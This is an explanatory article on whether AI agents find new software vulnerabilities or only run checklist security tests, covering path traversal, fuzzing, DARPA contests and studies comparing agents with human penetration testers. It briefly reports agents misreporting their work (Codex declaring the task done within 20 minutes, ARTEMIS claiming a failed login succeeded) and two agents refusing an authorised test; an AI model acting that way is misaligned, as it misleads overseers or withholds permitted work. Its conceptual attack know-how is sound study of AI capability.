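# Whether AI agents can find new software vulnerabilities or only run standard security checks

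## What is the difference between checklist testing and finding a new vulnerability?

Security testing is the practice of examining software or a computer network for weaknesses that an attacker could use, so that the owner can repair them first. In much of this work, a tester or a program checks the system against a list of weaknesses that other people have already described. In other work, a researcher studies a program, sometimes for months, hoping to find a mistake that nobody has reported. AI agents, systems in which a language model chooses and carries out the steps, now take part in both. It is hard to tell how much of their work is discovery and how much is fast, persistent checking without first separating the different meanings of "new".

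### One flaw and its names

Some websites let users upload a profile picture. The browser sends the picture with a file name, and the site's program adds that name to the path of its uploads folder to decide where to save the file. On most operating systems, a file name can include a short sequence of characters that means "the folder above this one". If the program doesn't check for that sequence, a user can choose a name that saves the file elsewhere on the server, perhaps overwriting a program that the server runs. This mistake is called path traversal, or directory traversal. *CWE-22*, an entry in the public catalogue of software weaknesses maintained by the American non-profit MITRE, gives almost the same example, a short Java program that takes the file name from the user's request and, without checking it, writes the upload to disk. Depending on the server, an attacker could use the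 mistake to run code or crash the system.

The missing check is a vulnerability, a flaw in software or its configuration that lets someone do what the system's makers meant to forbid. Many bugs are not vulnerabilities. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), which govern the standard public list of vulnerabilities, exclude behaviour that has no security impact but usually include insecure default settings. The rules also cover how to count vulnerabilities, which matters when someone announces how many a tool has found. Two errors count as one vulnerability if one does harm only when the other occurs.

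An exploit is an input or program that uses a vulnerability to achieve a real effect, such as running code on the target. For the upload form, the exploit would be a file with a chosen name and contents that the server will later run. A vulnerability exists before anyone writes an exploit for it, and for many vulnerabilities nobody ever writes one.

Path traversal is a vulnerability class, and the missing check in this upload form is an instance of it. The public catalogue Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) lists classes, while another, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), lists individual flaws in particular products. A class can have many instances. In 2026, the path traversal page in GCVE's public vulnerability database, *Common Weakness Enumeration*, showed 15,947 entries, though some may be duplicates. MITRE's selected examples include flaws in a chat program's custom smileys,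 a file server on a Bluetooth device and a tool for managing large language models. Researchers call a new instance a variant when it closely resembles a flaw already found elsewhere.

Well-known classes of vulnerability keep producing new instances. The US agencies CISA and the FBI complained in a 2024 alert to software makers, *Eliminating Directory Traversal Vulnerabilities in Software*, that the industry had documented both path traversal and its fixes for more than two decades. One simple fix for an upload form is to ignore the user's file name and give each file a random one. Yet 55 path traversal flaws were then on CISA's list of vulnerabilities that attackers had exploited.

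The flaw in the upload form is a zero-day until the software's maintainers learn of it, even if an attacker has been using it for a year. Once the maintainers know, they normally write a patch and disclose the flaw, and it becomes an N-day, where N is the number of days since disclosure. An N-day is public and usually patched, but it remains on every server whose owner has not installed the update. The faulty code is the same in both cases. Some writers use "zero-day" more loosely for any flaw without a patch, even if the maintainers know about it, and the vulnerability coordination centre CERT/CC avoids the term in its guide to disclosure.

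### Scanning, penetration testing and research

Suppose the upload form belongs to a product that thousands of companies run, and its maintainers have published the flaw and a patch. A company can use a vulnerability scanner to check whether it still has the flaw. The 2008 *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* from NIST, the US standards agency, describes how such a scanner works. The scanner first finds which machines on a network respond. It then identifies the programs running on them and their versions, often from the greeting a program sends when another computer connects. Finally, it compares the versions with a database of known vulnerabilities and reports the matches.

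A scanner of this kind can report only what is already in its database, and it finishes once it has checked every machine it can reach against the entries. The CVE list is the main public source for these databases. Organisations authorised by the CVE Program, many of them software makers, assign each vulnerability a number and publish a record of it. Because the list covers publicly disclosed vulnerabilities, matching software versions against it cannot find a zero-day.

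Even for known flaws, a person needs to check a scanner's matches. NIST warns that scanners have a high rate of false positives, or reports of vulnerabilities that don't exist. For example, if a company fixed its upload form by hand without changing the version number, the scanner would still flag it. Scanners also rate flaws one at a time, so they can rate several as minor even when an attacker could combine them into something serious.

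A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a system in order to report its weaknesses. NIST divides it into four phases:

- **Planning.** The testers and the owner agree on rules and goals, and nobody touches the system yet.
- **Discovery.** The testers scan the target, then compare what they have found with vulnerability databases and with their own knowledge.
- **Attack.** They try to exploit the suspected flaws, which confirms or refutes them. A success often gives access to further machines, and the testers return to discovery with that new access.
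- **Reporting.** This runs alongside the other phases and ends in a document that describes the vulnerabilities, rates the risk and advises on repairs.

OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, publishes a widely known list of things to try on web applications, the *Web Security Testing Guide* (WSTG). Unlike a scanner's database, the guide describes kinds of flaw and ways to look for them, without reference to any particular product. Two of its tests apply directly to the upload form, one for directory traversal and one for the upload of malicious files. Other entries leave much to the tester. One covers users who bypass the intended order of steps in an application, which nobody can test without first learning that order. Such mistakes are logic flaws, in which the code runs without error but enforces the wrong rule, for example by letting one user read another's data.

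A penetration tester starts with an agreed target, rules of conduct and, usually, a list of known kinds of flaw. The work is finished when the testers have covered the agreed ground and delivered the report, which doesn't mean that no flaws remain. The introduction to an earlier edition of the OWASP guide, *Testing*, set out 91 checks in 11 groups but stated that nobody can define a complete list of issues to test. The current edition adds a twelfth group, for the interfaces through which programs exchange data, and a test for prototype pollution, a class of flaw in JavaScript programs in which an attacker alters a template that many objects share.

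Albrecht and Jensen (2020) argue in *The Vacuity of the Open Source Security Testing Methodology Manual* that fixing the steps of a test beforehand gives coverage, but that those steps may not suit the system being tested. For example, if the method leaves out IPv6, the internet's newer addressing system, testers will miss attacks that use it unless they depart from the method. Albrecht and Jensen accept that set methods are useful in many cases, because the systems people test tend to resemble one another. Testers also do not follow the guides strictly. In a 2015 survey cited in the paper, 16 of 32 penetration testing firms named OWASP in general as an influence on their own method, but only three named its testing guide.

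A vulnerability researcher may have a program's source code or only a copy of the finished program, and starts without knowing whether it contains a flaw, where the flaw might be or which class it would belong to. Some researchers read code, while others use fuzzing, which means running the program on many generated inputs and watching for crashes. CERT/CC, which distinguishes discovery from scanning, also counts it as discovery when a user notices that a feature looks out of place.

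Vulnerability research has no natural end point. A project succeeds when the researcher can demonstrate a flaw and report it. If it ends without one, the program may be sound or the researcher may have looked in the wrong place, and it is usually impossible to tell which. An oracle, which is an automatic test of whether a suspected flaw is real, helps a great deal. A simple oracle for the upload form is to try to make the program write a harmless marker file outside its uploads folder, then check whether the file is there. Logic flaws are harder to test for, because somebody has to state the correct rule before a test can detect a breach of it.

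### Four degrees of novelty

A finding can be new to very different degrees, and each degree calls for different proof.

| What is new | Example with the upload form | What would establish it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (a known flaw) | A server still runs the version that the public record describes | A match with the existing record, and ideally a working demonstration |
| An instance of a known class | The same kind of missing check, in a product where nobody has reported it | A demonstration, and no earlier report of this flaw |
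| An attack technique | A reusable way of getting the climbing file name past the checks of many products | No earlier description of the method, for any product |
| A vulnerability class | The first recognition that a user's file name can redirect where programs write | No existing category that covers the underlying mistake |

An attack technique is a reusable method of triggering or using flaws. In "Zip Slip", for example, the attacker puts a file name that climbs out of the intended folder inside a compressed archive. The upload form checks only the archive's own name, which is harmless, and the flaw is triggered later, when other software unpacks the contents and writes them to disk. MITRE lists one instance in a software library for handling archives and another in a tool for installing software packages. It classifies both as path traversal because the underlying mistake is the same.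 Someone who devised Zip Slip would therefore have invented a new technique but not found a new class of vulnerability.

The line between an attack technique and a class of flaw is not always clear, partly because of how weaknesses are named. MITRE observes that they are often named after the attacker's manipulation, when the name should describe the error in the code. Some people use "directory traversal" only for file paths that move up through folders, while others also use it when the attacker supplies a full file path, which has the same effect. An unfamiliar manipulation can therefore look like an unfamiliar class of flaw.

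The catalogue is also a hierarchy. Path traversal, for example, belongs to a broader category for programs that resolve a name or reference to the wrong thing, and it contains two narrower categories, for relative and absolute paths. A new narrow category within an old broad one can accurately be called either a new class or an old one, so anyone who claims to have found a new class should specify the level at which it is supposed to be new.

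The table does not rank findings by the harm they can do. Most attacks probably rely on known vulnerabilities, and a routine path traversal flaw in a hospital's software may matter far more than an ingenious technique that works only in a laboratory. The order of the table also matches difficulty only roughly. A buffer overflow (a program writing past the end of the memory set aside for some data) in code that experts have searched for twenty years may be harder to find than a new technique against software that nobody has examined.

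### An unknown flaw can yield to a known method

Testing from a checklist can find new vulnerabilities if the checklist lists kinds of flaw to look for, because a known method can uncover a previously unknown flaw. A scanner that matches version numbers finds only flaws that are already known.

A standard test can find a new vulnerability, as the test for path traversal shows. OWASP's *Directory Traversal File Include* divides it into two stages. The tester first lists every place where the application accepts input, then tries each attack technique on each of them. This requires no invention, but if nobody has carefully tested a product's upload form before, the procedure may well expose a flaw that has no CVE record and is unknown to the maintainers. Some scanners can do the same to a limited extent because, as NIST notes, they send simulated attacks and report the ones that work.

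Conversely, exploiting a known vulnerability may require a new technique. The flaw may be public while nobody has published a way to exploit it, perhaps because the target's defences block the usual methods.

When an AI system is said to have found a zero-day, it means the software's maintainers did not know about the flaw. It doesn't show whether the system used a test from a twenty-year-old list or worked out something no tester had tried. Likewise, a system that uses only standard methods may still find unknown flaws. If enough software has never been thoroughly tested with textbook techniques, a system that applied them tirelessly could find a large number of zero-days.

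### What an agent adds

In this field, an agent is a language model that repeatedly runs a tool, such as a web browser or a debugger, reads the result and chooses the next step. The scaffold is the program around the model that supplies the tools, divides the work (sometimes among several copies of the model) and checks the output.

If the flaw in the upload form had not yet been reported, a version-matching scanner would identify the product, find no entry for it and move on. An agent might upload an ordinary picture, notice that the reply includes the folder where the server stored it, and send a second file whose name points one folder higher. If the server refuses that name, the agent can read the error message, guess what the check looks for, and try an archive instead. A database of the product's known flaws would not have led the agent through these steps, although an experienced human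 tester would recognise all of them.

In *From Controlled to the Wild*, Conde, Mendes and colleagues (2026), from the security company Ethiack and the University of Notre Dame, describe penetration testing in similar terms. They say it involves exploring a target, interpreting partial evidence, deciding which leads deserve attention and chaining actions together under uncertainty. They also say that earlier AI systems could do this only in narrow settings and that agents now do it in more open ones.

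An agent can also do pure checklist work. Its scaffold may take it through the OWASP tests one at a time, and its tools may include a scanner. So calling a system an "agent" is not enough to show that it discovered anything new. Judging a result requires knowing what people gave the agent at the start. They might have given it only the name of a product, or they might have included the class of flaw, the file that contains it and an oracle to confirm each guess.

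Agents are also less repeatable than scanners. A scanner with the same database makes the same comparisons every time, whereas a language model's output varies, and a small difference early in a run can send the agent down another path. Conde and colleagues therefore recommend running an agent several times on each target and reporting both the average per run and the number of distinct vulnerabilities found across all runs. An agent with modest results in each run may still find many vulnerabilities in total if it looks in different places each time. They also note that nobody knows every flaw in a realistic target, so an evaluator who checks an agent's findings against a list of known flaws may record a genuine discovery as a false positive until an expert examines it.

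## Why was discovery expected to be harder to automate?

Programs were matching software versions against lists of known flaws long before AI agents existed. Automating the search for unknown flaws looked much harder. Some of the reasons are mathematical and others come from people's experience of looking for flaws, but several are weaker than they first seem.

### No list to work through

A version-matching scanner finishes once it has checked every entry in its database. Nobody has a list of a program's unknown flaws, so a search for them has no definite end.

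*An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) explains why it is hard to estimate how many flaws a search has missed. An ecologist can estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking and releasing one catch, then counting the marked fish in a second. If few fish turn up twice, the lake probably holds many more. This method is hard to apply to fuzzing because it needs two independent catches, which fuzzing does not provide, and because it is often unclear whether two crashes come from the same flaw. A long search that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence of safety. *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening* (Böhme, 2024) gives the example of Suricata, a program that monitors networks for intruders. After years of fuzzing, it still contained a one-line mistake, a division by zero, that only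 a careful manual audit found.

The missing list is a problem for declaring a program free of flaws, but it matters much less for finding a flaw. Böhme also compares security tools to fishing nets, arguing that any net will let some fish through but is still useful. Human researchers have no list either, so lacking one doesn't put machines at a disadvantage to them.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

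Rice's theorem, a 1950s result in the theory of computation, appears to rule out automating the discovery of vulnerabilities. It states that no program can decide, for every possible program, whether that program has a given non-trivial property of behaviour. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others do not. One example is being able to write a file outside the program's uploads folder.

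The proof can use the upload form from the previous section. Suppose somebody had a perfect detector for path traversal, one that always finishes and is always right. For any program P, they could build a wrapper that first runs P in isolation, where P cannot touch any files. If P finishes, the wrapper saves an upload without checking its file name. The wrapper has the flaw exactly when P finishes, so running the detector on the wrapper would show whether P finishes or runs for ever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine this for every P, so the perfect detector cannot exist. Similar wrappers rule out perfect detectors for other kinds of flaw.

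Detectors can still be useful without being perfect. Böhme describes how some tools err towards caution and report flaws that do not exist, while others miss real ones. False alarms are also harmful, because a developer who receives enough of them may overlook a real flaw.

The theorem also does not rule out a search that only has to succeed sometimes. A researcher needs only one flaw in one program, and can confirm it by running the program. If some input makes the upload form write outside its folder, a machine that tries every possible input, and retries the slow ones with more time, will eventually find it. But the machine cannot always prove that no such input exists.

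The theorem also applies equally to classes of flaw known for twenty years and to those nobody has named. It does not limit a scanner that only reads version numbers, because a version number is not a behaviour of the program. People who review code also miss flaws and raise false alarms, so the theorem gives no reason to think they have a method that machines lack.

### The cost of blind search

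Trying inputs until one triggers a bug can take a very long time. Suppose some faulty code runs only when four bytes of the input match a particular value. Four bytes can hold about 4.3 billion values, so a machine making 10,000 tries a second needs about five days to try them all. Trying every eight-byte value would take about 58 million years, or 58,000 years with a thousand machines.

Fuzzing, which *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025) traces to work by Miller and colleagues in 1990, avoids some of this work by using feedback. Many modern fuzzers record which parts of the code each input reaches, then keep the inputs that reach something new and change them further. Böhme and Cadar explain in *Fuzzing* (2020) that this takes the search gradually deeper into the program. If a program compares the four bytes one at a time, each correct byte can lead to new code,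 so the fuzzer can find the bytes separately in at most 4 × 256 = 1,024 systematic tries. If the program compares all four at once, a guess with three correct bytes reaches the same code as a guess with none, so the fuzzer may again need up to 4.3 billion tries.

Symbolic execution handles that case better. It treats the input as a set of unknowns and follows a path through the program, collecting the conditions that the input must meet. A constraint solver then finds an input that satisfies those conditions. It can produce the four bytes almost at once. But each branch can double the number of paths, so thirty independent branches give more than a billion, and some conditions are too complicated for the solver.

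The obvious response to a slow search is to buy more machines. In *Fuzzing*, Böhme and Falk (2020) tested how much this helps by running two popular fuzzers on almost 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time in total. They calculated what more machines would have achieved by dividing the recorded times by the number of machines. This assumes that the machines share every useful input instantly and without overhead, so the real returns would be lower.

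Böhme and Falk found that adding machines makes it much faster to find the same flaws again. On a standard set of 25 programs with known flaws, 512 machines would need less than a minute to expose what one machine exposed in five hours and forty minutes. But each additional flaw required multiplying the number of machines. Böhme and Falk imagine a company that has stopped finding bugs with 25,000 machines, moves to 2.5 million and finds five critical ones in a month. Once the company has fixed those, an attacker using the same fuzzer on 250 million machines could expect to find at most five more.

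The reason lies in how unevenly flaws respond to random inputs. Let pᵢ be the chance that one random input triggers flaw i. The chance that n inputs all miss it is (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ, so the expected number of flaws found after n inputs is

S(n) = Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ]

with the sum running over all the flaws. The term for any one flaw stays near zero until n approaches 1/pᵢ, then climbs towards one. Imagine a program with three flaws, which respond to one input in a thousand, one in ten thousand and one in a hundred thousand. A thousand tries will probably find the first flaw, but the second takes about ten times as many and the third a hundred times as many. If rarer and rarer flaws continue in this way, every tenfold increase in effort yields about one more.

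This rule is an empirical regularity, and Böhme and Falk describe cases where it fails. Extra machines help much more if only one flaw remains or if all the flaws are equally hard to trigger. In one of their tests, the gains for three of six programs were smaller than the rule predicts. The rule also assumes that the fuzzer stays the same, whereas a better fuzzer changes the chances of finding each flaw. Cornelius Aschermann, one of several practitioners they quote, points out that a fuzzer with a description of the input's grammar can cover more code with a fraction of the computing power. The need for exponentially more computing power is therefore a strong argument against scaling up a blind search, but a weak one against a system that reads the code and chooses its inputs for a reason.

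Even fuzzing, which searches blindly, was finding bugs on a large scale by then, at least the kinds that crash a program. Google had been running it continuously on more than 25,000 machines since 2016, and had found about 16,000 bugs in its Chrome browser and 11,000 in other open-source projects, though not all of them were vulnerabilities.

### Rules that nobody wrote down

A fuzzer relies on crashes because they are easy to recognise. Developers can also add sanitizers, checks that stop a program when it does something plainly wrong, such as reading memory it has already released. Sanitizers detect whole classes of flaw without any information about what the program is for.

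Many flaws break a rule that no such check contains. In 2018, Google released a version of Android with Markup, a tool for cropping pictures. Five years later, researchers found that Markup marked part of the picture as cropped but left the data in the file. Someone who cropped the number out of a photograph of a credit card might therefore have shared the number anyway. Markup did not have to crash to leak the data. Böhme uses the case to show that people sometimes recognise a security rule only after somebody has broken it.

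A mathematical proof does not remove the difficulty. Researchers wrote about 200,000 lines of proof for seL4, the 8,700-line core of an operating system, to show that it did not leak secret information. Four years later, the Spectre attack showed that secrets could be inferred from small differences in how long a processor takes to do its work, which the proof had not covered. Böhme adds that even with the problem known, it is hard to write a rule against timing leaks that a machine can check, because many processor features affect timing and each may need its own definition.

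Logic flaws in ordinary business software often raise the problem. Bajaj, Mei and colleagues (2026) observe in *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* that a missing permission check is an absence of code, and that what code should be there depends on the application.

So no general-purpose test can recognise every security flaw, and a tool built around crashes will miss many of them. A machine might still be able to work out the missing rules. Anyone who knows why people crop pictures can state the rule that Markup broke, and a system that drew on documentation, the names in the code and general knowledge might propose that rule and then write a test for it. Bajaj and colleagues report that agents can produce such tests for particular applications. The seL4 case is harder because specialists in security proofs had left out the relevant behaviour. The lack of an automatic test also makes it harder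 to automate the invention of attack techniques.

### Little feedback along the way

Even with a reliable oracle, a search can fail because nothing indicates that it is getting close. Bajaj and colleagues describe a flaw, now patched, that survived in the Linux kernel from January 2022 to March 2026 despite continuous fuzzing and several rounds of code review. It was in the part of the kernel that combines several network connections into one. To send a message over all of them, the kernel makes a copy for each connection except the last, which gets the original, and then discards the original. If somebody adds another connection at exactly the wrong moment, the kernel treats two connections as the last and uses the original again after discarding it.

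The flaw occurs only when sending a message and adding a connection overlap within a very short interval. A fuzzer may already have run both pieces of code many times, so a near miss reaches no new code. Without feedback that it was close, the fuzzer spends its effort elsewhere. Bajaj and colleagues found the flaw by using a language-model agent to identify related functions in the two areas and direct a fuzzer towards them. This information about how the code fitted together helped make up for the missing feedback. Early AI agents also depended heavily on hints about where a flaw was or what it was.

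Some attacks need several weaknesses at once. Thomas Ptacek, a veteran vulnerability researcher, recalls an attack of this kind on Ruby on Rails, a popular framework for building websites, in *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked*, an essay he and Erin Ptacek posted in March 2026. Rails accepted data in a format called YAML, the code that read YAML could create any kind of object, and an attacker could string together the start-up code of certain objects to run commands on the server. All three details had existed for a long time before somebody combined them.

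Combinations like this multiply the work. If a framework had 1,000 such details, there would be about 166 million possible sets of three, and a tester who could recognise only the complete attack might have to try most of them. If the tester can confirm each step separately, 1,000 checks per step, or 3,000 in total, are enough. In the Rails case, a tester could have checked whether the site accepted YAML before looking for a way to use it. A chain of flaws is therefore hardest to find when the early steps have no visible effect.

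### The machines of 2016

The US defence research agency DARPA brought the existing methods together in a contest called the Cyber Grand Challenge. In the final, in Las Vegas in August 2016, seven machines competed for more than eight hours without human help. They had to find flaws in programs that nobody outside the contest had analysed, prove the flaws by attacking their opponents, and repair their own copies of the programs.

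The organisers had removed some of the difficulties of real research. The programs ran on a special operating system that offered only seven basic services, whereas an ordinary system has hundreds. Each program contained at least one flaw, so the machines did not have to determine whether one existed. A referee system served as the oracle by judging the attacks automatically.

Mechanical Phish, the machine that came third, alternated between the two main techniques. Its fuzzer ran until it stopped reaching new code. Symbolic execution then calculated inputs that would pass the checks blocking the fuzzer, and the fuzzer continued from those. *Rise of the HaCRS* (Shoshitaishvili, Weissbacher and colleagues, 2017) reports that the machines in the final found and exploited flaws in 20 of the 82 programs.

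A few of the results impressed the experts. According to Communications of the ACM, one machine proved a version of a notorious flaw in the Sendmail email program, which was so difficult that researchers had published papers on why automated tools could not find it. The machines also found flaws that the organisers had not planted. The winner, Mayhem, went on to play against human teams at the DEF CON hacker conference and finished last of 15. Mike Walker, who ran the contest, had said in DARPA's (2016) announcement of the results that any finish except last place would be shocking.

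Shoshitaishvili and colleagues, some of whom had worked on Mechanical Phish, thought the machines had trouble with the programs' logic. Mechanical Phish had no example of a sensible input, so it began each fuzzing run with the single word "fuzz". Symbolic execution could force a program down the other side of a particular branch, but it wasn't guided by goals such as winning a game, which might take a long series of sensible moves and open up a large new area of code.

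The researchers tested the idea by having people help an automated system with 85 of the contest's programs, all with text that a person could read and type. The helpers tried to reach functions that no earlier input had reached. They saw examples of earlier sessions and a list of messages that nobody had yet made the program display. Most needed no security training, and the researchers recruited many of them through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. The automated system found 36 bugs alone and 56 with non-expert help.

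Much of what the machines lacked in 2016 was an ordinary computer user's understanding of games, menus and commands. Language models offered a possible substitute, and DARPA's next contest, the AI Cyber Challenge, encouraged teams to use them. *SoK* (2026) reports that seven systems worked for about 143 hours on 53 projects based on real software in the August 2025 final. The systems also found 18 zero-days in open-source software already in use, as Bajaj and colleagues note.

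### Does discovery need creativity?

Many people in the field explained the gap between machines and experts more broadly, saying that people kept "the edge in strategy and intuition", as Computerworld put it in its report on the 2016 contest. The team behind Mechanical Phish wrote in the hacker magazine Phrack (2017) that existing tools captured "only a subset of the skills of a hacker". Shoshitaishvili and colleagues argued more specifically that a person can use intuition to try an input very different from any earlier one, while symbolic execution makes only small changes to earlier inputs.

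*Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (2022) expresses the idea in a mathematical model. One number sets how fast a tester finds flaws at first, and another sets how much harder each flaw is to find than the one before. The difficulty rises more slowly for creative testers. In a simulation, simple fuzzers found nothing more after a few months, but more creative testers were still finding flaws ten years later, even when they worked more slowly. This shows why creativity would matter, but not that only people have it. One of the model's scenarios is an AI system as creative as a human and ten times faster.

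Ptacek thinks the creativity argument misdescribes most of the job. In *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked*, he argues that researchers find vulnerabilities by matching known classes of bug to code, then working out whether an attacker can reach the faulty code and use it. He estimates that researchers have spent 20% of their time on computer science and the rest on what he compares to enormous jigsaw puzzles. A language model has learned from published descriptions of those bug classes and a vast amount of source code. A test can show whether an exploit works, and an agent will keep searching for as long as somebody pays for it.

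Ptacek's example is the code that draws fonts. Exploit developers once spent long periods learning how font libraries arrange their data in memory. The subject had little intellectual interest for them, but they studied it because font code is complicated, handles data that attackers can supply, and is part of every browser. Few experts were willing to put the same work into a printer or a hospital's database, and Ptacek thinks this shortage of attention protected such products as much as good engineering did.

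The essay, including its 20% figure, is an experienced practitioner's judgement rather than a measurement. Ptacek draws on 15 years of paid work, in which the findings with the most impact "tended to be the boring ones", and on conversations with other researchers, none of whom disputed the direction of the forecast. One response, *Vulnerability Research Isn’t Cooked; It’s Burned Beyond Recognition* (2026), also agrees with him. *The Industrial Age of Hacking*, which describes an assembly-line process for teams of human bug hunters, provides some independent support. Its evidence suggests that teams do better when they look broadly across many targets before going deep into any one. If an organised routine can improve such "intricate, manual work", at least part of the skill does not depend on individual inspiration.

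Ptacek also reports an objection from the person he considers the smartest vulnerability researcher he knows. This colleague agrees that agents will produce working zero-days in almost everything, but regards those as variations on well-documented themes. The colleague doubts that agents can match the most sophisticated human work, because many techniques have never been published and a model may not be able to reconstruct them from published material. Ptacek concedes that this leaves a place for people at the very top of the field, but he expects agents to take over most of the remaining work, because most exploit development "isn't new science".

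## How well do agents test live systems for known kinds of weakness?

If Ptacek is right that most security work consists of matching known patterns to a target, agents should do well at penetration testing, where the client mainly wants to know which known weaknesses a running system has. Since 2025, researchers have tested agents on a working university network, websites modelled on real breaches, and simulated company networks.

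### From a list of addresses to a report

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) describes ARTEMIS, a penetration-testing scaffold that researchers at Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and the company Gray Swan AI built and compared with human professionals. The user gives ARTEMIS blocks of network addresses, a login and a list of prohibited actions, and ARTEMIS turns these into a long list of tasks. A supervising model then takes over the list and assigns tasks to sub-agents, each with instructions written for its task.

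A sub-agent first maps the network. It sends a brief signal to every address to see which hosts (computers and other devices) reply, then tries the most common services on the addresses that don't. A closer scan identifies what the interesting hosts are running, such as file sharing, email or remote login.

So far, the agent has done little that a scanner couldn't. It then has to decide which results to investigate. In one run, the scan found a directory server, which holds details of a network's users. ARTEMIS immediately checked whether the server would respond to someone who hadn't logged in, and found that it would. One of the human testers also noticed a vulnerable directory server but never went back to it.

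A server the agent has broken into might contain a password that works on other machines, or connect to a part of the network outsiders cannot reach. The agent can then go back to scanning, as human testers do. Finally, a separate part of ARTEMIS checks that each suspected weakness is in scope and not a duplicate, tries to reproduce it, and writes the report.

### Ten professionals and 8,000 hosts

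Lin and colleagues ran their comparison on the computer science network of a large research university, with about 8,000 hosts in 12 blocks of addresses. They paid ten professionals $2,000 each and asked them to work for at least ten hours. The professionals and agents used the same kind of virtual machine, and the professionals also had student accounts on the network. Two versions of ARTEMIS each ran for 16 hours, but only the first ten hours counted. One version used GPT-5 throughout. The other switched between supervising models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and used Claude Sonnet 4 for the sub-agents.

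Each valid finding earned points for technical difficulty and severity:

- D + E + W if the tester exploited the weakness
- D − 0.2E + W if the tester only confirmed that it was there

D is how hard the weakness is to detect and E is how hard it is to exploit, both on scales from 1 to 10. W is the severity weight, which rises from 1 for an informational finding to 8 for a critical one. For example, a default password on a server's management controller scored 3 + 3 + 8 = 14 points.

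| Tester | Submitted | Valid | Total score | Place out of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best professional | 13 | 100% | 111.4 | 1 |
| ARTEMIS, mixed models | 11 | 82% | 95.2 | 2 |
| Second-best professional | 8 | 100% | 90.0 | 3 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 11 | 55% | 53.2 | 7 |
| Codex, GPT-5 | 7 | 57% | 38.6 | 11 |
| CyAgent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 57% | 23.6 | 14 |
| CyAgent, GPT-5 | 5 | 80% | 19.4 | 15 |

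The mixed version of ARTEMIS had nine valid findings and finished ahead of nine of the ten professionals. Its rank doesn't depend much on the scoring formula. It would have come second on severity alone and third on difficulty alone. It would also have come third on the number of valid findings, because two professionals had 13 each.

The scaffold made a large difference. GPT-5 beat five professionals when it ran in ARTEMIS, two when it ran in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, and none when it ran in CyAgent, a research scaffold. Codex reported the task complete in under 20 minutes. Claude Code and MAPTA refused the task, and Incalmo stalled while still mapping the network.

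In their abstract, Lin and colleagues report that some versions of ARTEMIS cost $18 an hour, compared with $60 for a professional. The $18 version came seventh. The version that came second cost $59 an hour, about the same as a professional. The ARTEMIS figures cover only model fees and leave out the pay of the researcher who watched the agents throughout.

ARTEMIS also raised more false alarms than the professionals. The organisers rejected seven of the 22 findings from its two versions, but only two of the professionals' 71. In one case, ARTEMIS reported that a default password had worked because the server replied that a page had loaded successfully. The login had failed and the server had returned ARTEMIS to the login form, which a person looking at the screen would have seen at once.

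Graphical interfaces led ARTEMIS to make a more serious mistake. Eight of the professionals discovered that anyone could take over a Windows machine through TinyPilot, a device for controlling a computer's screen and keyboard remotely. ARTEMIS struggled with TinyPilot's interface, searched online for flaws in that version, and reported some minor configuration errors instead. Working from the command line helped ARTEMIS with one old server. Modern browsers would not open the server's management page because its encryption was out of date, and the professionals gave up. ARTEMIS set its command-line tool to ignore the problem and got in.

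The university's staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions they would normally have blocked. The professionals also had much less time than the one or two weeks a commercial test usually takes, which may have kept them from carrying out some deeper attacks.

### Old weaknesses that the owner had missed

None of the nine valid findings from the mixed version of ARTEMIS was a new kind of flaw. Seven came from passwords or access settings:

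- a directory server that answered anonymous users
- management systems with factory passwords or none
- network equipment with default passwords
- a file server open to anyone, which was already hosting malware
- a shared folder where an intruder could plant a lasting back door
- a smart-lighting controller that anyone could reconfigure
- an environmental monitor with the same problem

The other two were outdated remote-login programs and name servers that an attacker could feed false addresses. The published scores imply that ARTEMIS confirmed these two without exploiting them.

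On Lin and colleagues' scale for detection difficulty, anything a vulnerability scanner can detect scores 2, and four of the nine findings got that score. None scored above 4, the level for weaknesses found with public hacking tools or a fairly demanding manual search. A separate scale rates how hard a weakness is to repair. Its top three scores are for weaknesses the owner cannot readily fix, including zero-days without a patch, and no finding by a person or an agent scored that high.

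Two of the flaws that the professionals found were probably closer to new discoveries. One was an SQL injection, in which a program treats text from a web form as part of a database command. The other let an attacker store a malicious script in someone's profile page. Both were new instances of very old kinds of flaw, and because they were in what appear to be the university's own applications, no public database would have listed them. ARTEMIS missed both in the main test, and the GPT-5 version found them later only with hints.

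The findings were still useful, because servers with factory passwords remained on the university's network even though it already ran a commercial scanner every month and had strict rules on patching. On a network this size, somebody has to act on thousands of scan results, and an agent can follow up many of them at once. ARTEMIS ran up to eight sub-agents in parallel.

### One website or a whole domain

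Wiz Research and Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges* shows how much easier testing becomes when somebody has already chosen the target, compared with a university network, where a tester has thousands of places to start. The two security companies built ten websites, each with a weakness modelled on a real incident. As in a capture-the-flag contest, an agent proved success by retrieving a secret string, called the flag. The companies tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the results reflect the models available in the second half of 2025.

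When the companies pointed the agents at one website at a time, the agents solved nine of the ten challenges. Counting failed attempts, six cost less than $1 per success and the other three cost between $1 and $10. Some of the real flaws behind the challenges had earned human researchers far more, up to $27,500. The agents recognised clues very quickly. In a challenge based on a bank, one agent identified the site's software from the layout of an ordinary error message, tried a diagnostic page that owners of that software often leave exposed, and found the flag in six steps.

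The companies then gave the agents the whole domain that hosted the challenges and asked them to find whatever they could. The agents no longer solved all nine, and each success cost 2 to 2.5 times as much. They jumped between sites and tested superficial problems, whereas the human tester concentrated on promising signs.

The one challenge that no agent solved required finding a password left in the public history of the company's code, but the agents kept attacking the website directly. In another challenge, the flag was in an openly accessible folder called "uploads". Agents that had left that word off their own lists of folder names never opened the folder and tried sophisticated attacks instead.

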